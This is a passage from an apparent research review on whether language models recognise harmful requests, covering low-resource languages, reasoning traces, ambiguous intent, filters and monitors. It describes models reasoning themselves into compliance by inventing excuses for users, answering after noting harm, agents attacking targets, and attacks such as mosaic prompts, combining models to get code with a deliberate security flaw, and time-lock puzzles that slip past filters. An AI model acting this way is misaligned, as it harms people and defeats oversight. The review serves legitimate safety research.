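| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% → 63% | 14% → 20% | 32% | 68% |
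| Gemma-2-9B | 70% → 91% | 10% → 11% | 94% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% → 48% | 6% → 7% | 50% | 50% |

Across the three models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, closing about half of the gap with high-resource languages. Refusals of harmless requests rose by about three points. For Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement came without examples in the target language. Llama needed those examples, because the version of the method trained only on high-resource languages made it refuse fewer harmful requests than before.

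The requests that the models still answered suggest a different problem in each model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed nearly all of them, so a better classifier might help. In Qwen, the classifier had usually been right and the method had added the direction, but the model answered anyway. This was especially common in Amharic, where it happened for 52% of all harmful requests. Either something after that layer fails in Qwen, or the direction has less influence on its replies in Amharic than in English.

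### Harmless requests that look harmful

The harmless half of PolyRefuse comes from Alpaca, so a score that separates the two halves may measure topic or style instead of harm. Balani and Panda argue that Aziz and colleagues' conclusion depends on this choice of harmless prompts, and they tested it with hard negatives.

They trained probes only on English requests, then tested them on nine other languages. The easy test used AdvBench and Alpaca. The hard test used XSTest, which pairs harmless requests that sound alarming with similar requests that are harmful. The table shows AUROC for English and seven of the nine languages. Back-translation scores measure how closely a text resembles the original after translation into the language and back, with 100 as a perfect match.

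| Language | Back-translation score | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
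| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

Moving from the easy test to the hard one lowered Qwen's AUROC by 0.003 in English and by an average of 0.276 in the three low-resource languages. Aya's fell by 0.002 and 0.251. In Amharic, the probes barely separated the two halves of XSTest.

Balani and Panda mistakenly describe the 200 XSTest prompts in their harmful group as "safe requests" written to resemble unsafe ones. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, which they made by editing the safe prompts as little as possible. Balani and Panda's harmful group is the same size as the unsafe set, so the mistake is probably only in the wording. Even swapped labels would not change the results, because AUROC here measures only whether a boundary learned in English still separates the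 same two groups after translation.

### Translation quality and word splitting

Poor translation could also lower AUROC, and translations into low-resource languages tend to be worse. Balani and Panda therefore compared languages with similar back-translation scores. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across all nine languages, the size of the fall was still related to resource level after they adjusted for translation score (partial correlation 0.70, p = 0.04).

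This control may miss the errors that matter most for XSTest. Röttger and colleagues built some of its safe prompts around words with two meanings and figures of speech, such as killing time or making someone explode with laughter. If a translator renders "kill" literally, the translated request may sound violent or make no sense, but the back-translation will still contain "kill" and the score will stay high. Balani and Panda used a small translation model, which may make more such errors in Telugu than in French.

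They also examined word splitting. Languages that are rare in the training data usually need more tokens per word. Qwen used 8.2 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, compared with 1.1 in Mandarin. Heavy splitting might weaken whatever signal reaches the end of the request.

Resource level was no longer a significant predictor after adjusting for both splitting and translation score (0.28, p = 0.47), and neither was splitting after a similar adjustment (0.56, p = 0.12). Nine languages are too few to separate these explanations. Splitting can't be the only cause, though, because Qwen splits Hindi slightly more than Amharic, yet its AUROC fell by only 0.069 in Hindi, compared with 0.416 in Amharic.

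Two other differences between the tests complicate the result. The harmful requests changed along with the harmless ones, because the easy test used AdvBench and the hard one used XSTest. Balani and Panda also chose the layer that worked best in English for each test, so they read Qwen at layer 13 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. Some of the fall could come from the later layer being less similar across languages.

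The probes' training data included no examples in the target language. Their failure in Amharic therefore shows only that the English boundary does not work there, and the model might still represent the distinction in another way. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation itself degrades, but showing that would require a probe trained on Amharic examples.

### African languages and local phrasing

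In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for the English refusal signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests were along the English refusal direction in each language, as a percentage of the distance in English. If the groups were 10 units apart in English and 1 unit apart in Hausa, Hausa would retain 10% of the signal.

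Most combinations of model and language retained less than 10% of the signal. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, with 27%. Two groups can be close together and still overlap very little, so a small distance is compatible with the high AUROC that Aziz and colleagues report. But Amharic in Llama had a retained signal of −7%, meaning that harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the direction separated the two well above chance in every language. The studies used different requests, layers and directions, any of which might explain the conflict.

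Oppong and colleagues also tested whether local phrasing hides harm. Native speakers corrected literal translations, then rewrote them to suit how people in their communities would express the same intent. The average probability that a model would begin a standard refusal barely changed, from 1.05% for literal versions to 1.15% for local ones. This measure doesn't count refusals in unexpected words or languages, but the result suggests that changing the language mattered far more than the cultural rewriting.

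Inside the models, the literal and local versions differed from harmless requests in very similar ways. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode the concepts but do not connect them to refusal. The similarity could equally come from shared topics and vocabulary, whether or not the models recognised any harm. One Swahili reply is more telling. Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had clearly understood what the request asked for.

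The repair that Aziz and colleagues developed also worked on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages. Native speakers wrote or edited the requests, some of which concern local risks. Depending on the model, the refusal rate was 6% to 16% before the repair and 60% to 89% after it. Because IndoSafety has no matching harmless requests, these results do not show whether the repair would also make the models refuse ordinary questions about the same local subjects.

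### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The two results are compatible. Aziz and colleagues showed that a usable difference remains between plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests in many languages where models often fail to refuse. Balani and Panda showed that a boundary learned in English becomes much less reliable in low-resource languages when the harmless requests look harmful. Neither result shows whether models in those languages detect harm itself or only an alarming topic.

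Balani and Panda suggest adding the English harmfulness direction to see whether it restores the separation between XSTest's safe and unsafe requests. At the layer where the direction is added, it moves every request by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot restore the separation there. A better test would apply the repair from Aziz and colleagues to safe and unsafe requests that look alike and count how many of each the model refuses.

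Native speakers would need to write the harmful and harmless pairs in Amharic, Swahili and other low-resource languages, so that translation could not obscure the difference between the requests. The researchers would check that the model could explain what each request meant. They would then train one probe on English pairs and another on pairs in the target language, and repeat the repair with a random direction of the same size.

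If Aziz and colleagues are right, the repair should make the models refuse the harmful requests again but still answer most of the harmless ones. If the models detect only alarming topics, the repair should make them refuse both. If the English probe fails and the local-language probe succeeds, the model represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests in a form that the English probe misses. If both probes fail on requests that the model can explain, the model most likely did not recognise the harm.

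## What models write before they answer

If a model writes in its reasoning that a request is harmful, it has recognised the harm in words, and researchers can read that judgment without using a probe. They can then count how often a model writes this and still answers the request.

### A refusal signal that drops at the end

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to track refusal through the reasoning of several open models. They trained the probe to tell refusals of AdvBench requests from answers in ordinary chat, then applied it at every token from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning. In models that often gave harmful answers, the refusal score rose, levelled off during the reasoning and then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Before the fall, the score was about as high as in safer models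 of the same family, which showed little or no drop.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models recognised the harm, but that something then suppressed the refusal. They traced this suppression to a small number of attention heads. Switching off 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%, so those heads do affect refusal.

The claim about recognition is less well supported. In the probe's training examples, harm and refusal went together, so a high score midway through the reasoning could reflect a harmful topic instead of an intention to refuse. The drop in the score at the end could then be the point where the model's plan to comply becomes visible.

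### Reasoning that explains the harm away

*Self-Jailbreaking*, by Yong and Bach (2025), examines what chat models write before they answer, after developers have trained them further to reason about mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. Afterwards, they did so for between 60% and 95%, without any jailbreak. The cut-off for a harmful answer was low (2 on a scale from 1 to 5), so some of these answers may have been only mildly harmful.

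In roughly 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model, the reasoning contained a sentence in favour of complying. For example, one model's reasoning about a request for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop included the assumption that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. In more than 85% of the cases with such a sentence, the reasoning also contained a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. GPT-5 identified the cases, and about 94% of those it flagged were correct in a check against 250 hand-labelled examples.

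Activations from one model, s1.1-7B, suggest that it recognised the harm and then partly lost that recognition before it answered, which is slightly different from recognising harm and failing to act on it. In 102 cases, Yong and Bach measured perceived harmfulness and compliance before and after the sentence in which the model excused the request. Perceived harmfulness fell by 2.9 points and compliance rose by 3.1. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without an excuse, neither measure moved by more than 0.2. Adding the perceived-harmfulness direction straight after the excuse brought back refusals. The model's own excuse worked much like a false excuse from a user.

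### Counting the warnings that models ignore

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, separated the two kinds of failure on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which includes both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. They used Llama Guard to identify the harmful answers and Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether the reasoning before each one had explicitly noted a risk. The reasoning had done so for nearly 80% of the harmful answers, and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. Two human experts largely agreed with the automatic labels (correlations of 0.83 and 0.85).

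Mao and colleagues then sorted these cases by how the model got from noticing the risk to answering. DeepSeek-R1 assumed that adding a warning would be enough in 57% of them, and reinterpreted the user's intent as innocent in 41%. The other four models had similar proportions. The warning cases therefore make up about 53% of all DeepSeek-R1's harmful answers, and they are the clearest written examples of a model recognising a risk and answering anyway. The reinterpretations, about 38%, are more like the cases that Yong and Bach found, where the model's judgment changed.

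Such counts need a comparison with harmless requests. If a model remarks on risk whenever a subject is sensitive, a remark before a harmful answer is weaker evidence that it judged that request harmful. The counts also depend on how a remark is defined. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) reports that models knew the question was harmful in about 80% of harmful responses. But Yang counted any response containing a phrase from a list that included "never", "cannot" and "is not", which are all common in ordinary answers.

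Current models also note harm and go ahead anyway when they work as agents. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, often alongside statements that the targets were simulated.

### When more reasoning reveals the harm

Reasoning can help when a model has to work out what a request is for. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) divided each of 100 AdvBench requests into incomplete pieces, which a model had to combine to discover the aim. They tested 15 models and counted a reply as safe unless it fully met the harmful aim. When the request appeared whole, an average of 95% to 100% of replies were safe, depending on the length of the surrounding text. When it was in pieces, 55% were safe with no surrounding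 text, and 42% were safe in a text of 64,000 tokens.

GPT-OSS-20B correctly reconstructed 95% to 100% of matching harmless tasks, so failure to combine the pieces can't explain this result. The model also wasn't refusing every task in this form.

Fu and colleagues then varied how much GPT-OSS-20B reasoned and sorted its failures into Mao and colleagues' categories. The table covers 900 replies across the three levels of reasoning effort, with the pieces spread through a 16,000-token text.

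| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe replies | Unsafe, harm not identified | Unsafe, answered with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low reasoning effort, 78% of the unsafe replies followed reasoning that did not identify the harm, almost the reverse of what Mao and colleagues found. Such failures became much rarer as the model reasoned more, while cases where the model warned of harm and then helped anyway rose from 22% to 43% of unsafe replies. More reasoning thus seems to have helped the model recognise harm more than it helped the model act on that recognition.

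Some of the apparent change in recognition could come from the length of the reasoning. At 311 characters, it is only a few sentences long, so the model may have noticed harm without writing it down. But extra room to write can't by itself explain why safe replies rose from 7% to 76%. In the larger GPT-OSS-120B, high effort helped most where the pieces were hardest to find. It raised the share of safe replies from 12% to 63% in the longest texts, compared with 72% to 92% when there was no surrounding text.

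Rivasseau's finding that safety training holds once a model's reasoning has translated a cipher into English fits this pattern.

### When more reasoning raises the risk

Yang compared nine models with reasoning on and off, or with similar models that did not reason, and found that jailbreaks usually succeeded more often with reasoning. The success rate of one automated attack on Qwen3-8B rose from 23% to 40% on AdvBench. In some cases the rate fell, as it did from 76% to 55% for an attack on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The comparison may also have been uneven, because an example given to the judge models treated the reasoning as part of the answer, so a model could have been marked as harmful for what it wrote while thinking.

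Yang also found that harmful answers followed longer reasoning. This doesn't show that length caused the harm, since answering a request takes more planning than refusing it. Yin and colleagues have better evidence. When they cut the reasoning short and made poorly aligned models answer immediately, the models refused more often.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open models a mix of harmful and harmless prompts and sampled 32 replies to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning made a difference, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds of prompt, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Reasoning mostly moved the models' thresholds for refusing and did not consistently make them better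 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Whether reasoning helps or hurts in an experiment could depend on how openly the request states its aim and on what the model learned to reason about. Combining scattered pieces of a request can reveal an aim that the model had missed, but when the request states its aim openly, a model that reasons further is more likely to find an excuse to comply. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason over written safety rules, whereas the models in *Self-Jailbreaking* learned from mathematics, science and code.

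The evidence doesn't separate these conditions, because the gains from extra effort come from GPT-OSS models. Repeating the experiment with a model trained to reason only about mathematics would show whether that model also becomes safer when it has to piece the harm together.

The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) reports that models spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety when they refused an attack than when it succeeded, and that this share fell as attacks became more complex. But a model that is about to refuse will write more about safety, so the larger share could result from the decision to refuse.

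### How much the words decide

Ri and colleagues found that they could often predict whether a model would refuse before it had written any visible reasoning. A probe on the activations at that point predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. They compared the probe with a text classifier that was given only the first token of the reasoning. A classifier given the request might also have predicted refusals well. An early plan to refuse or comply also does not show whether the model recognised harm.

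Ri and colleagues also tested whether changes of direction in the reasoning affected the answer. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched between refusal and compliance at least once. The researchers cut the text just before and just after each switch, and sampled 100 answers from each point. If 97 answers were refusals before a switch towards compliance and 96 were refusals after it, the new argument had made no detectable difference.

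Between 71% and 92% of switches had no significant effect on the answer. About three quarters came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. Switches that did have an effect usually moved the answer in the direction they supported.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that the reasoning text plays a larger role in the answer. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five reasoning texts and then five answers from each text. Answers that followed the same text were much more alike than answers that followed different texts. In GPT-OSS-20B, holding the reasoning text constant reduced the average standard deviation of compliance to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

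For some prompts, whether a model complied depended on the reasoning it wrote first. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, the first sentence of that reasoning often determined the outcome. On a request about identity theft, compliance averaged 0.98 when the model began as if the question were its own, and 0 when it began by noting that someone else was asking. Both openings named the crime, so mentioning the harmful subject did not determine whether the model complied. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually as the model reasoned.

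These results are compatible. A model given the same prompt has the same activations each time it starts to write. If it refuses on some attempts and complies on others, the difference must come from the words it happens to write. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that most of this variation comes from the reasoning. For most of the prompts that Ri and colleagues tested, however, the usual outcome was the same with or without reasoning, so the words had less effect on whether the model refused.

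### Reading the reasoning as evidence

When a model writes that a request is harmful and then gives the harmful help, its text is direct evidence that it recognised the harm but did not refuse. The evidence is weaker if the model writes an excuse in between, because it may no longer have judged the request harmful when it answered.

Reasoning that doesn't mention harm is harder to interpret. When Yong and Bach asked their models directly whether StrongREJECT requests were safe, the models called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. A model that doesn't mention harm may therefore be able to recognise it, though asking could prompt a judgment it would not otherwise make. In one case from *Chain of Risk* (2026), the prompt presented a harmful request as content for a game. The reasoning looked fairly harmless, but the answer contained usable harmful instructions. A reader can't tell from the text alone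 whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and accepted the fiction as a reason to answer.

An excuse in the reasoning does not always lead to compliance. After Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with examples of reasoning about safety, about 37% of its safe replies came after reasoning that contained an excuse. Inserting reasoning can reverse a model's refusals, as it did for GPT-OSS-20B, but this shows only that inserted text can change an answer. A model's own reasoning may have less influence.

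## When the text cannot settle the intent

Most of the tests so far use requests whose wording hides a harmful meaning, which a careful enough reader could find by decoding the cipher or recognising what the bland phrasing refers to. Other requests have no hidden harmful meaning. Someone worried about their parents and someone planning a fraud can both ask for a list of common scams in the same words. A model could interpret that request perfectly and still be unable to identify which of them sent it.

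### Text, intent and context

Schwarz expresses the problem as a relation:

*H* = *h*(*T*, *I*, *C*)

*H* is the correct label, harmful or harmless. *T* is the text of the request, *I* is what the person intends, and *C* is the context, including the person's role, their target and whether they have permission. The relation specifies only that *H* can depend on *T*, *I* and *C*, not how they combine.

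A model that is given only *T* must treat identical texts alike. Suppose 100 people send the same request and five of them mean harm. If the model answers, it is wrong about five people, and if it refuses, it is wrong about 95. More training can teach it that about 5% of such people mean harm, but not which ones. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which studies how users react to refusals, therefore labels each query and its scenario together as benign, malicious or ambiguous.

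People can add context to a request, such as saying that they have permission to test a system, but the text can't prove that this is true. Schwarz's matched pairs don't test this problem, because the harmful and legitimate requests in each pair are for different things. The probes that flagged most of his legitimate requests missed a difference that was present in the text.

### Requests that either user could send

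Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, first tested a simple filter. They had 11 models rate how likely each request was to be seeking harmful output, and blocked those a model rated as likely. Harmful requests recast as code got through only 2% of the time, while those phrased as questions about the past got through 75% of the time. Xu and colleagues then used another model to expand harmful requests into detailed, ordinary-looking ones. The more successful version of this attack passed the filter 96% of the time and, with no filter, drew answers judged unsafe 95% of the time. The judge counted any information that could plausibly be misused as unsafe, so many of those answers may have been of little practical use to a criminal.

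The title overstates how alike these requests are. When Xu and colleagues described the attack's typical features to two of the filter models, the same version passed only 4% to 28% of the time, depending on the model and test set, so the text must have contained something that revealed the attack. But they acknowledge they did not measure how many harmless requests the improved filter would block. It might also stop honest people who describe their situation in detail.

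Their user survey comes closer to covering requests that either an honest or a malicious person could send. They explained to 95 people that refusing could turn away honest users and responding could help malicious ones, then asked them whether a model should respond to seven requests.

| Request | Should respond | Not sure | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scammers obtain personal information, to prevent it | 57% | 28% | 15% |
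| Common scams, to check whether parents were victims | 54% | 33% | 14% |
| Gaslighting tactics, to recognise them | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| How a burglar in the news did it | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| How hackers in the news broke into a website | 23% | 42% | 35% |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Names of pornographic sites, to block them for a child | 10% | 18% | 73% |

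The people asking about burglary and hacking gave the same reason, curiosity about a news story, but twice as many respondents wanted a response to the burglary request. The parent who wanted to block websites gave a protective reason and got the least support. Respondents therefore seem to have judged the subject as well as the stated purpose. They also disagreed about every request, although they all had the same information, so perfectly recognising what a request could be used for would not settle whether to answer it.

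### Harmful aims split into harmless steps

A person can also divide a harmful aim into requests that are harmless on their own. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this a mosaic prompt. For example, a malicious program may consist of functions that each have ordinary uses. Someone who knows how they fit together can request each one in a separate conversation, so a filter never receives the whole program.

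The method is limited because the user must already know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, and the model does not reveal this by supplying the pieces.

Someone can also split the steps between different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tried to obtain working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus almost always refused, while Llama 2 70B was usually willing but rarely able. When Opus wrote secure code for an ordinary programming task and Llama then added the flaw, the combination succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. Neither model alone succeeded in much more than 3%. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, which rose from 24% alone to 50% with Opus. GPT-4 judged the results, so security experts might have counted fewer successes.

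The request Opus answered contained nothing harmful, so there was no harm for Opus to recognise. It could have prevented this misuse only by refusing ordinary programming work.

### What memory can add

When all the steps go to one model in one conversation, remembering earlier messages can help. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that a model without memory can't be both completely safe and useful in this setting. Suppose an honest user and an attacker send the same message, and the answer would give the attacker the last piece they need. A model that sees only this message must answer both with the same probability, *q*, which is also the attacker's chance of success. To guarantee that no attack succeeds, *q* must be 0, and then the honest user never gets an answer. Letting the model see a fixed number of recent messages does not solve this, because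 the revealing message may have come earlier.

Their solution is a "watchman", a running record of whatever earlier information matters for safety. Under their assumptions, it lets a model block every attack and still help some honest users. An exact record may need exponentially many states. With 20 pieces of information, for example, a user might already have any of 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

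The guarantee also requires the model to refuse some honest users when whole conversations are ambiguous. The proof counts an answer as unsafe if any attacker could have reached the same point in the same way and gone on to cause harm. If an honest user and an attacker have had identical conversations, the model must therefore refuse both. A record of one conversation also does not include what the user asked from another account or asked another model.

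Monitors that read the whole exchange do fairly well. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested them on 1,165 simulated conversations with AI agents, about half of which pursued a harmful aim in steps. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.95. But all the monitors did poorly when they had to flag a conversation after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it achieved the overall aim. Timing matters because some harms, such as sending stolen data, can't be undone.

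### What theory says about filters

Glukhov and colleagues give two further arguments that filtering can't be perfect. One uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether that program's behaviour is permitted. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A filter could also block every program it can't verify, but it would then block many useful ones.

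The other argument is about encoded answers. If a model can apply any reversible code, and the user may know how to reverse it, any innocent-looking text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that must block every text that could be an encoded forbidden answer therefore has to block everything. However, a filter that also checks the user's instructions might detect the request for an encoded answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof does not cover filters that combine inputs with outputs, and they did not consider methods that use a model's internal states.

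In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. An attacker puts a harmful instruction inside a puzzle. The model has time to solve it, but the faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof requires a model that solves such puzzles and follows the instructions inside, and Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour is contrived.

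Here the text does contain the harm, so a reader with more time could find it. The result shows a limit of filters that use little compute, and it supports the earlier argument by Wei and colleagues that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model. It does not show that a model can't recognise harm in what it has decoded.

All these proofs concern worst cases. They show that no filter can stop every attack without blocking useful requests, but a filter that stops most attackers may still be worth having.

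### When harmful requests are rare

Even a good detector will be wrong about most of the requests it flags if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
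|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching all 100 harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate would raise the share of correct flags only to 1.0%. Reducing false positives would raise it far more, but this is hard to do without missing more harmful requests. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with equal spread, catching 90% of harmful requests requires a *d′* of 3.6 at a 1% false-positive rate and 5.0 at 0.01%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95, like the monitors above, has a *d′* of 2.3 and would catch only about half of the harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate.

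Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is much rarer in practice than in a benchmark, and they measure how much of it a monitor catches with its false-positive rate capped at 10%. But that cap could still allow 100,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

False-positive rates also change with the traffic. The thresholds that Karne set to flag 1% of WildChat requests flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chats. In the example, that would mean 20,000 to 36,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. When he raised the thresholds to restore the 1% rate on LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 requests that Gemma had answered only when they were worded more softly, up from 177.

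### How costs set the threshold

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the cost of answering a harmful request and *R* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Answering has an expected cost of *pM*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Refusing is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*)

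If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse when *p* is above 10%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. For the detector with a 1% false-positive rate, refusing every flagged request makes sense only if *M* is more than about 111 times *R*. A ratio that high is plausible for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but much less so for a question about picking a lock. *M* should include only the harm that refusing would prevent, which may be small if the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

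This makes refusals harder to interpret as evidence of recognition. A model may be right to refuse a request that is almost certainly innocent, because the rare exception would be so harmful. It may also be right to answer a request that turns out to have come from a criminal. That answer should not count as missed recognition, because the model did not have the information it needed to recognise the intent.

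### Refusing or answering in part

Refusing an ambiguous request denies help to every honest person who sends the same text. A partial answer gives them some help, and training can encourage such answers. The grading instructions that Yuan and colleagues published for OpenAI's method classify intent as benign, malicious or unclear, and a partial answer can score three out of four for helpfulness.

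A vague answer can still be unsafe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks and tested 20 models on them. On the ambiguous versions, a judge model rated 58% of high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that an overview can still reveal useful mechanisms and weak points. When the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, only 19% of answers were rated unsafe. The models chose how to answer each prompt, so they may have given high-level answers to the riskier ones, which would make high-level answers look worse than they are. Turning the request into a safer task can also fail an honest user, who may need exactly the detail that the model leaves out.

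Uppaal and colleagues then took the ambiguous prompts that each model had answered unsafely, showed them to that model again without its answers, and asked what kind of response was appropriate. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, which suggests that they had not recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal. This is consistent with recognising the risk but answering anyway, although the question may have prompted a judgment that the model had not made before. Wording also affected the responses. In 25% of sets of five paraphrases, a model answered some safely and others unsafely.

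### Asking the user

A model can also ask what the request is for. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,970 conversations in which a user with a harmless purpose began with a request that looked harmful. The first reply supplied between 11% and 38% of the information the user needed, depending on the model. When the user explained their purpose over the conversation, this rose to between 37% and 75%. Complaining about a refusal without adding information did not help.

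The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply also rose. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it went from 7.9% after the first reply to 12.2% by the end of conversations with explanations, and for Qwen3-Next-80B it went from 9.4% to 65.0%. Part of the increase came from the length of the conversations, since a longer conversation gives a model more chances to say something harmful. Qwen's average harmfulness score, on a five-point scale, rose by 2.4 points with explanations and by 1.8 without them. Conversations that began with a complete refusal ended up about as harmful as the others.

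All the simulated users were honest, so the experiment does not show whether explanations help a model tell honest users from malicious ones. Their usefulness depends on how easily a malicious user can give the same explanation. Suppose 1% of the people sending a request mean harm, and 90% of honest users can give a convincing reason. If 80% of malicious users can also give one, hearing it lowers the probability that the user means harm only from 1% to about 0.9%. If only 10% of malicious users can, the probability falls to about 0.1%.

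Questions also take up the user's time. Under OpenAI's published rule, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), a model should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear. In one of their system prompts, Gupta and Tanwisuth give the model a more specific instruction, to ask a single question if the missing context could change which safety policy applies.

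### Using evidence about the user

Schwarz suggests authenticated evidence of a person's role, ownership and permission, along with rate limits and human review, though he did not test such a system. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend access controls, which give trusted users more freedom and limit what untrusted users can do. Authenticated evidence supplies some of the context that the text can't prove. It also avoids relying on a user's own claim of authorisation. Such claims seemed to make refusal more likely for the students Campbell and colleagues studied.

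Some developers now verify users' identities to decide who gets access, but a verified identity does not reveal intent. An employee with permission to test a company's systems can misuse the model's answer, and an attacker can steal an employee's account. Verification also requires users to give up some privacy, and honest people who can't prove their role, such as students and independent researchers, may get no more help than an anonymous attacker.

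## Training recognition to hold up

More training can't help a model work out which of two people sent the same request. It may still help when the harm can be recognised from the text but the model, or the guard model in front of it, misses the harm because of the wording, as happened with many of Karne's indirect requests.

Some training experiments are designed to make a model's recognition of harm depend less on how a request is worded. Others strengthen the link between recognition and refusal, or change what a model does when it is unsure.

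### Teaching a guard to look past wording

Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, one of the guards he had tested. He trained it on 450 of his 647 harmful requests and kept the other 197 for testing, so no version of a test request appeared in the training data. In some runs, the training data contained each harmful request only in its original wording. In others, it contained a "ladder" of indirect, direct and blunt versions of each request, all labelled "unsafe".

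After each run, he reset the guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary messages. Gemma answers 105 of the indirect test requests, and the third column of the table shows what share of those the guard caught. The last two columns cover 24 outside sets of harmful prompts, which include persuasive rewrites, ciphers and translations.

| Harmful training data | Harmless training data | Answered requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | XSTest flagged | Outside sets caught | Persuasive prompts caught |
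|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% | 12% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts and OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% | 0% |
| Ladders | Ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% | 58% |
| Ladders | Ladders | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
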